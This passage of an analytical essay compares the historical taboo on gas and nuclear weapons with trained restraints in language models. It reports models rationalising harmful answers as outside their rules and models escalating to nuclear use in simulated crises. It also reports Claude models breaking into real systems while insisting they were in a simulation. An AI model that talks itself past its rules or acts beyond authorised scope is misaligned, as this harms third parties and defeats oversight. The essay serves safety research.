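A conversation with the model would not have revealed this. Baines and colleagues found that the altered model knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as the unaltered one. A government that had dropped its objection to gas might also go on professing it, but its officers would have to know that the objection had been dropped before they could act, whereas the model has no equivalent group that must be told.

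The change can also be unintentional. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a small model that had been trained on documents about compassion for animals. After further training on 5,000 ordinary examples of helpful answers, its score on a test of that value fell from 60.2% to 35.7%, although nobody had trained it against compassion. When it was trained on 5,000 programming examples instead, it scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from its starting score.

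Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such side effects in reinforcement learning mathematically and arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. In training, an answer "reproduces" when an update makes it more probable. A trait that tends to appear in highly rated answers will therefore spread, even if the ratings aren't based on it, and one that tends to appear in poorly rated answers will become rarer. A restraint that often lowered a model's ratings on everyday work would then weaken, though this is an inference from the equation that they did not test.

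Some trained traits have held up better. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training in honesty, openness to correction and similar traits into ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests it had not been trained for. When they then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, its medical answers got worse, but its conduct on other subjects declined far less than a comparison model's. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come partly from reinforcement learning in general. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the effect of reading about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training also rewarded harmless behaviour.

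These results are less contradictory than they look, because trained traits have mostly lasted where later training reinforced them or was unrelated, and have given way where it rewarded the opposite. The case of helpfulness and compassion for animals doesn't fit neatly into either group. An aversion in a hostile AI would be least likely to last if the AI gained control of its own training, since its other aims would give it a reason to remove the aversion. A general can be argued out of an aversion but can't retrain himself to remove it.

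### When breaking the rule seems to save lives

A restraint can also weaken while a state still observes it. By late May 1945, American forces had taken heavy losses on Iwo Jima and Okinawa, and they expected worse in an invasion of Japan's main islands. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance. He told the secretary of war that the gas need not be the newest or deadliest and that it could be kept away from civilians. He argued that gas was no less humane than the phosphorus and flamethrowers American troops were already using. Japan surrendered before the American government had adopted the proposal.

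Political scientist Thomas Dolan's *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013) explains Marshall's proposal to use gas with research on sacred values, the things that people refuse to trade for money or convenience. People asked to give up a sacred value for an ordinary gain tend to be outraged and won't consider the offer. But if the gain is also sacred, the choice looks tragic instead of shameful, and a decent person can think it through. Marshall could raise the use of gas with a colleague because it was meant to save American soldiers' lives, whereas using it to save money would have been unthinkable. On this account, a taboo is weakest when a war is going badly or many people are dying, which is also when a leader has most use for the weapon.

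Language models have a comparable weakness. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that many successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards work by setting its norms against each other. Developers train models to be both helpful and harmless. If a user describes a situation in which refusing seems unhelpful, the model may produce content it would otherwise withhold. In Millière's view, fine-tuning creates only shallow dispositions, and the answer depends on which one the wording activates most strongly. People also have quick reactions, but they can stop and ask which obligation matters more in the case at hand.

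Confidence tricksters exploit the same conflicts in people, but Millière replies that people mostly fall for this when they are hurried, tired or upset, and that they can learn to resist it. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are a harder test for the argument. Those that Millière examined in early 2025 sometimes noted a safety concern in their reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Kutasov and colleagues later improved models' conduct by teaching them reasons, which suggests that training can go somewhat deeper than this, but they did not test resistance to trickery.

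In both failures, the agent gives up a restraint for another value it was also taught, and a description of the case makes this easier. In Millière's cases, a user invents the conflict and deceives the model, whereas Marshall faced a real conflict and made the argument himself after years of thinking about war. His case is therefore a problem for Millière's remedy, deliberation, because it protects a rule against a stranger's tricks but also lets an intelligent agent find the exception it wants.

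There is now some evidence of models doing what Marshall did. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a short constitution that included a rule against causing serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. The constitution delayed the change. After 60 rounds, the model answered 60% of these requests harmfully, compared with 82% for the original model trained with the same rewards, but after 120 rounds the two rates were about equal.

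The two models differed in their reasoning. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model with the constitution wrote that its rules did not cover the request, for example because the weapon was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. Marshall made the same kind of argument when comparing gas with flamethrowers. He did not dispute the rule against cruelty, but denied that it covered gas.

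The resemblance has limits. Khursheed and colleagues used one fairly small model and openly rewarded the bad behaviour, so the rewards may have produced the answers and the excuses together, whereas Marshall reasoned from a wish to save lives. Their results also complicate the case for teaching reasons, because constitutions that justified the rules failed about as much as one that only listed them, and with the same sort of excuse. Some of the training survived outside the rewarded behaviour. For example, the model lied little more than before.

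A narrow disposition toward restraint should be worded as a clear line. A hostile AI would nearly always have some other value to weigh against its restraint, and it would be clever enough to notice borderline cases. Schelling's case for a clear line therefore applies even to an agent that is weighing its own values rather than bargaining with anyone else.

### What training can do that a society cannot

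Training still has some advantages. An aversion spreads unevenly through a society, as the difference between Truman and Eisenhower shows. If a company succeeds in training a restraint into a model, every copy of that model has it, and the company can use the same method on the next model. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to each model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

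Researchers can also repeat training with one thing changed. Kutasov and colleagues made their advice conversations in several steps, and in the last step a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When they left that step out, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Historians can't rerun the 1920s without the chemical industry's scare campaign to see whether gas would still have become taboo.

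Developers can put a model through thousands of staged temptations before anyone relies on it, which no army can do with a general. But a test is only as good as its resemblance to real situations, and training can make the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on situations close to their test improved its behavior there but not much elsewhere, so the improved score was a less reliable guide to its behavior in general. They say that a perfect score on their tests does not rule out harmful conduct in situations they have not thought of.

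## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

Language models learn from writing that condemns nuclear weapons and from writing that plans their use, so researchers have to look at models' choices to find out whether they have absorbed the taboo. The usual method is to put a model in charge of a state in an invented crisis. Rivera and colleagues did this with five models in 2024. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, though violent and nuclear actions were rare. Those models are long out of date, but three studies from 2026 tested more capable ones. All three included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so comparing its results across the studies gives some idea of how much a model's behavior depends on the test.

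### Payne's crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne loosely based the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a far larger army.

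Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The model used the signal to announce what it intended to do, but its action did not have to match, so Payne could measure bluffing. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced.

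The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw a description of each action but no numbers. The side that took the more drastic action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use, which means striking military targets with smaller nuclear weapons. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, where neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

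| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of strategic attack or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All three models recognised that moving from conventional to nuclear weapons was an important step, but they mostly discussed it in terms of advantage. Payne told Axios that the models "are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The models instead drew a line between battlefield use of nuclear weapons and all-out war. Claude threatened the enemy's major cities in 9 of its 14 games but never started an all-out war. Payne treats this as a bright line, but Claude lost little by observing it, because once either side had used a nuclear weapon, threatening to destroy cities gained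 almost as much territory as destroying them.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, some of them only symbolic, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne offers several explanations for the models' lack of a nuclear taboo. In people, the taboo may depend partly on fear and on images of Hiroshima, and models that reason about nuclear war in the abstract may not acquire that feeling. Their training data also includes a great deal of Cold War strategy that treats battlefield nuclear weapons as usable. Or the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, since no crisis between great powers has yet pushed leaders far enough to break it.

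### How a deadline changed GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2's restraint depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in only one of six open-ended games, and it lost all four of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six out of eight. On the last turn of one game, its reasoning described the alternative to a nuclear strike as "certain strategic defeat". Restraint is generally harder to sustain when the parties will have no later dealings, but a taboo is supposed to hold even then.

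The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. In one deadline scenario, Payne told the models that an enemy strike was coming and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the instructions mentioned the nuclear taboo but said that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. A model that uses nuclear weapons after reading such instructions is partly following the suggestion in them.

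Nuclear use is harder to explain away in one deadline scenario, where two states competed for mineral deposits. Whichever state held more territory after 15 turns would win the whole mining concession. The loser faced economic and technological decline but not destruction, and the scenario contained no recommendation to use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 played this scenario twice, used nuclear weapons both times, and won both games.

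The figure for all-out war, by contrast, overstates how often the models chose it. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne gave each nuclear action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more drastic. This rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one game the model had chosen a final warning, and in the other a set of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, rightly objects to Payne's claim that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far. It adds that both games ended at once, so the model could not respond to the accident. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

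Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation instead of a prohibition. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation, but a high threshold does fit the results. GPT-5.2 needed a strong reason to use nuclear weapons, and even then it tried to limit the damage. This restraint is closer to the prudence that some scholars see in how states behave than to Tannenwald's taboo.

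### The same decision as a single question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It used 151 short scenarios written by experts in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence or two to raise the pressure. They ran every version five times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

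In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The models recommended one of the two nuclear options in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers; both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear force made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none. Jensen and colleagues call this consistent with the nuclear taboo, but worry that models that suggest nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal.

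The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some of this variation is unimportant, such as switching between threatening conventional force and using it. But on 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. These prompts produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. An aversion that holds in only some runs offers little protection, because one failure is enough for a launch.

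The country a model advised made more difference than the added pressure. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers were nuclear when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The models seem to have learned how particular governments talk about these weapons and to tailor their advice accordingly. This is knowledge of human norms, but knowing that a government has renounced first use is different from being averse to first use.

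### Why the figures are so far apart

Payne's 95% is the share of games in which either side crossed the threshold at any point, while the benchmark's 2%, from Jensen and colleagues, is a share of individual answers. An average game in Payne's study gave the two models about 31 choices between them. Even if each choice had only a 5% chance of being nuclear, independent of the others, about 80% of such games would include at least one nuclear choice.

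Payne's results can be counted in roughly the same way. The models made about 650 choices, and Payne lists 28 at or above the tactical level, excluding choices made on the last turn of a game. Even if all of those final choices were nuclear, the total would be only about 11%. The rate of nuclear use per choice is therefore between 4% and 11%, and it may be lower because the count includes threats against cities as well as strikes. Adding milder nuclear signals and threats brings the rate to at least 40%, compared with 8% to 23% in the benchmark. By this count, the models in Payne's games were still several times more likely to turn to nuclear weapons than those in the benchmark, rather than fifty times.

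The rest of the gap probably comes from how the studies were designed. A benchmark question involves no earlier loss of territory and no later turns. In Payne's games, the opponent kept escalating, and the model had a record of earlier turns in which the bolder side tended to gain ground. Frightening language alone does not seem to be enough, since GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear answers rose by only about four percentage points when Jensen and colleagues told it that its state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. This explanation remains an inference because nobody has yet tested the same scenarios in both formats.

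### Reasoning in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the fear of retaliation by giving nuclear weapons to only one of two imaginary countries. The model advises the nuclear-armed country and makes a single decision, in the last round of a contest over a resource. A launch destroys the opponent and wins at once. Touchent told the models that their leaders "expect" them to win, and said nothing about civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of nine models, three situations and four languages 30 times.

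Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Their training had evidently given them some restraint, but it depended on how the question was framed. When the launch was a move in a game, all nine models were willing to discuss it and most were willing to launch.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a launch, first in English and then in Japanese, for five of the models.

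| Model | Losing badly | Tied | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when it was already winning and had nothing to gain. It had recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its benchmark answers and had reached the tactical level in 64% of its games for Payne. Its behaviour depends so much on the set-up that no single figure can measure how averse it is to nuclear weapons.

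The language in which the model reasons matters most. Touchent showed this by telling Claude Sonnet which language to reason in during runs where it was winning. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. A Claude model translated the prompts, which could have biased the main comparison, but translation cannot explain the difference between runs that used the same English prompt.

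In Japanese, Claude often brought up moral considerations that the prompt had left out. When Sonnet was winning, it used words such as "civilians" or "moral cost" in 80% of its Japanese runs and 43% of its English ones. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs that contained such words and 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent points out that Japanese has a set of words for people, pianos, trams and trees that survived the atomic bombs. But the Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared only once across 8,646 pieces of reasoning. Sonnet also never launched when it was winning in French, which has no such set of words. Memory of the bombings may contribute to the effect in Japanese, but it cannot fully explain it.

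The first column matters most for the comparison with states, because a country that is losing badly gives up its only chance of victory by holding back, while one that is already winning gives up nothing. When losing badly, Sonnet launched in 90% of its Japanese runs, but Opus held back in 57% of its Japanese runs and accepted certain defeat. One of Opus's explanations was that a nation which chooses genocide to win does not deserve victory. Deterrence cannot explain this restraint, since nobody could have retaliated, and of all the results in the three studies it most resembles a taboo.

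The resemblance is fragile, since the same model held back in only 10% of runs in English. An American official's opposition to nuclear weapons probably would not have depended on which language he was speaking. A hostile AI could also choose which language to reason in.

### How much the test invites escalation

A test with a scoring rule that rewards escalation will probably produce escalation. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a simulation whose designers expected the near-universal nuclear use that Payne had found. Instead, the models kept finding ways to avoid escalation, even after the designers gave one side additional tactical nuclear weapons. Up to that point, both players had set their own goals. When the designers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

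The result weakens Payne's finding as a description of what models do by default, but it is not reassuring about hostile AI. The models were restrained until they were given a strong aim, and a hostile AI has strong aims by definition. This does not establish that a hostile AI would abandon restraint, though, because a model told to win may use nuclear weapons out of obedience, and a better-trained model might refuse. None of these experiments shows how a model would treat a restraint that conflicted with an aim of its own.

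The list of options could also push models towards force. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it 19% of the time in the escalation scenarios. Most of the alternatives they proposed were variations on the listed options, often with conditions attached, and only one of the 40 alternatives across all subjects included anything nuclear. The original list therefore does not seem to have distorted the benchmark much. Payne's games had a different problem. The models had plenty of peaceful options, but the rules made choosing them a way to lose.

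AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to a machine, so studies like Payne's test a role that AI will never have. This is a reasonable objection to using the results to forecast nuclear war. It matters less for whether models have absorbed a human aversion to using nuclear weapons, because a test can reveal a disposition without predicting where that disposition will matter.

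A more serious problem is that none of the three studies gave the same task to people, so nobody knows whether 95% is unusually high for players of that game. People who face no real consequences may also be quick to fire. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, but that exercise had no nuclear options. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares models' actions with records of how states behaved in crises between 1945 and 2015, but the leaders of those states faced real consequences, unlike the models.

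Newer models have also replaced the ones in these studies, and training could have made them more or less restrained than the versions tested. The effects of goals, deadlines and language appeared in models from several companies, so they are more likely to carry over to newer models than any single reported rate.

### When a simulation turned out to be real

Many people who would never hurt anyone will fire nuclear missiles in a video game, and nobody concludes that they lack a conscience. The simplest defence of the models is that they were also treating the crisis as a game, which assumes that they can tell a game from reality and will behave differently when the consequences are real. In 2026, several cybersecurity tests went wrong in a way that provided evidence about both assumptions.

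An outside company built exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three of these cases. Anthropic thought at the time that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

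By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case and changed its mind. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence against this. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies of the model, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

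Researchers at Anthropic then reran the episode from various points and edited the evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed this.

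These incidents did not involve nuclear weapons, and the models had been told to carry out an attack, so they do not show that a model would launch a real missile. They do weaken the defence that the models in simulated crises were only playing a game. A model with a task to finish may keep believing that it is in a game because the belief lets it continue, much as Khursheed and colleagues' model decided that its rules did not cover a small weapon. However, Mythos 5 stopped when it could no longer doubt that the situation was real. This suggests that reality makes some difference, though a hostile AI might well still have some doubt when it first gets a chance to do serious harm.

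Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions, this time after the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose rather than through a configuration error. Newer models did somewhat better in a simulated copy of the most serious incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the lower figure to predict their conduct in the real world.

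## Decisions that many people can block and decisions made by one model

In the simulated crises, one model's answer was enough to launch a nuclear weapon. A real launch involves many people. Advisers can argue against it, officers can stall or refuse, allies can withdraw their support, and voters can punish the leader afterwards. Few of them are veto players, people or bodies whose refusal is enough to stop a decision, but each adds a chance for restraint. In 1945, for example, Admiral William Leahy opposed Marshall's proposal to use gas.

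### The submarine B-59

The best-known example comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US Navy blockaded Cuba to keep out Soviet missiles. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for the island, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American ships and aircraft cornered one of them, B-59. Peace News retells, and then qualifies, the popular version of the story, in which the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo but needed the consent of two other officers. In that version, one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, prevented a nuclear war by refusing.

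The witnesses' accounts are more complicated. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, Orlov, who led the signals intelligence team on board, recalled that explosions had shaken the hull for hours, the temperature had reached 45 to 50°C in most compartments, and men were fainting. He said Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't mention a vote or a refusal.

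Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the danger later, when B-59 was on the surface. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Ketov said searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft convinced Savitsky that the war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. In this version, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

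Ketov was not on board, but two officers who were there partly support both stories. Peace News, citing the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that they remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared while the submarine was under water, then changing his mind. One of them also described the second alarm on the surface, though in that account the order did reach the control room. In his only known public statement, from 1997, Arkhipov played down the whole affair and did not mention any part he had in it.

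It is also unclear whether Arkhipov had a formal veto. In a press report reposted by the National Security Archive, the historian Svetlana Savranskaya said that two other officers would have had to confirm the order. Yet the captains had also received oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed their submarine, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Arkhipov probably helped prevent a launch, but none of the witnesses clearly describes a veto. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov's advantage was a better view of the Americans. Such a second opinion can stop a disaster even if nobody has the right to refuse, as long as the second person is not making the same mistake as the first.

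### Who can stop a launch order

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This power rests largely on policy tradition, which the government first wrote down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The Congressional Research Service says that military leaders and Congress do not have to agree to the order and that neither can overrule it. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that the chairman was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. If enemy missiles were already in the air, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

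Officers are required to obey only legal orders, so they have some room to refuse. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a revised order. In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped President Donald Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* notes that nobody has corroborated the claim and that it conflicts with established protocol. Some members of Congress want a real veto, at least over first use, and in 2025 they introduced bills to restrict first use.

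The premise that many people can block a nuclear launch is therefore weak for the United States, the country with the best-documented record of restraint. Other people have had more influence before the president gave any order, as they did when Truman and Eisenhower were considering using the bomb. They have not always urged restraint. During the Cuban crisis the Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes followed by an invasion, but President John F. Kennedy overruled them. The Joint Chiefs did not know that 80 nuclear warheads were already on the island.

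Dictators face even fewer vetoes. If fear of Allied gas restrained Hitler, it did not require anyone around him to refuse an order. In Iraq and Syria, enough officers were willing to carry out gas attacks. Vetoes therefore explain less of the restraint shown by brutal regimes than of the restraint shown by democracies, and the restraint of brutal regimes is the part of the weapons record most relevant to hostile AI.

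### What the public would allow

Public opinion could prevent the use of a weapon, because a leader who expects outrage at home may never order it. Researchers study this with survey experiments, in which they describe an invented crisis to several groups of people, change a detail from group to group, and compare the answers. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about striking a target that belonged to an al-Qaeda affiliate. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and support for a nuclear strike rose dramatically when it was more likely than a conventional one to destroy the target. People who opposed nuclear use seemed to worry mainly about setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies, which is closer to prudence than to a taboo.

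Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's 2017 study gave respondents a modern version of the choice Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, as War on the Rocks describes it, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can order an invasion that will probably kill another 20,000, or end the war from the air. About 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear attack on a city that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost as many approved when it would kill 2 million, according to a talk by Sagan that The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that Americans' support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

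In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) reused the Iranian scenario with 2,957 Americans and varied the number of soldiers who would die if the ground war went on. The United States would win with or without a nuclear strike. Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was 13.8% when the scenario gave no figure for military deaths and 50% when the figure was 40,000. Between the same two conditions, support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers.

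Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found a much stronger aversion in *Too brutal for war*. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans to each compare ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian arms factory during a conflict with Japan. Each strike randomly combined one of six weapons with a 65% or 95% chance of success and "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" deaths. Because the combinations were random, the researchers could separate the effect of the weapon from the effects of casualties and success. The table shows how much each weapon changed approval, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with a conventional weapon.

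| Weapon | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Chemical | −0.73 |
| Biological | −0.76 |
| Nuclear | −0.91 |

Raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" reduced approval by 0.57, so people objected more to a nuclear weapon as such than to a large increase in deaths. Given a choice between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a 65% chance, respondents chose the non-nuclear one 76% of the time. Fear of a counterattack does not easily explain this preference, since about 87% expected one after a conventional strike and about 88% after a chemical one. However, Allison and colleagues did not ask how severe the counterattack would be, and a nuclear strike on Russia or China might bring a nuclear reply.

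The surveys' results differ partly because respondents faced different choices. In the earlier scenario, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and using the bomb would save American soldiers. In the later one, the enemy had nuclear weapons, respondents often had a reasonable alternative, and their choice did not decide whether thousands of Americans lived or died. Together, the results suggest that the public restrains a leader who has other good options but permits nuclear use when many of its own soldiers would otherwise die. A leader is most likely to want the weapon in the second situation.

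Even a strong public aversion restrains a leader only if the leader pays attention to it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, by the same three researchers, points to evidence that policymakers, officers and legislators are sensitive to public opinion about the use of force. But the Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine despite the controversy. Foreign publics may object more strongly. Schwartz (2024) quotes a Cold War assessment that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while a larger share of Western Europeans would doubt that it was just.

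Goddard and Larkin consider this survey literature theoretically flawed as a guide to why states have not used nuclear weapons. One weakness is that respondents answer alone, in a few minutes, with no colleagues present to show shock. If a taboo depends on people reminding one another of it, such surveys will tend to underestimate its strength.

### Why five refusals can be worth no more than one

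Involving many people is a stronger safeguard when they think differently from one another. Suppose a launch needs the cooperation of five people, each with a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the launch is stopped about 83% of the time. If all five always make the same decision, the chance that nobody refuses is 70%, the same as if the launch needed only one person.

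Real groups fall somewhere in between. If the five act as one 80% of the time and independently the other 20%, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.17, or about 59%. That is much closer to the 70% for one mind than to the 17% for five independent ones. The officers of B-59 had shared the same heat, exhaustion and lack of news for days, so their judgements were far from independent. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov's judgement was independent enough because he was standing in a different place from the others.

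Copies of one model have the same weights and so are likely to have the same faults. Their answers still vary, partly because a program picks each word somewhat at random from the options that the model rates as likely. This is one reason why models in the nuclear benchmark often gave different answers to the same question. The variation makes shared faults easy to miss, because five copies that sometimes disagree may look like five separate judges.

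Copies of one model are not independent checks, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model has a gap in its training, so that it approves a forbidden act 95% of the time in one situation out of ten but only 1% of the time in the other nine. Its average approval rate is 10.4%. If five copies were independent, all five would approve about once in 82,000 cases (0.104⁵). In fact they would all approve about once in 13, because every copy has the same gap (0.1 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.077). Randomness in the copies' answers protects against occasional slips but does very little against a fault they share.

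Copies of a hostile AI might share an aim as well as a blind spot. Each would then have a reason to approve what the others proposed, so a committee of copies would not be an independent check. Copies can still differ if they have seen different things, as when fresh copies of Anthropic's model were better at recognising a real target. A fresh copy may catch a mistake that grew out of a long and misleading task, but it is unlikely to object to an aim that all the copies learned in training.

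### When any one copy can act alone

Adding people makes an act less likely if all of them must agree to it, but more likely if any one of them can do it alone. Two Soviet generals in Cuba ordered the shooting down of an American spy plane at the height of the missile crisis, and the Americans assumed that Moscow had decided to escalate. The Soviet Union also sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes, and any of the four captains might have started a war.

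A restraint that looks reliable in a single copy of a model can be unreliable across many copies. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with an independent 0.1% chance of breaking some rule. The probability that at least one copy breaks the rule is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that probability below 1%, each copy would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000.

If all 1,000 copies behaved identically, the chance of any breach would be 0.1%, but a breach would involve every copy. The expected number of copies in breach would be one, the same as if they behaved independently. People could probably recover from one misbehaving copy, but perhaps not from a thousand acting together.

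Deployed copies usually fall between these extremes, probably depending on their tasks. Five copies judging the same order face the same situation, so a shared fault affects them all. When 1,000 copies do different jobs for different users, their situations vary, and one of them may encounter the situation that exposes the fault. Sharing weights therefore removes most of the benefit of a committee while leaving much of the danger of having many agents who can act alone.

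### Replacing the people who might refuse

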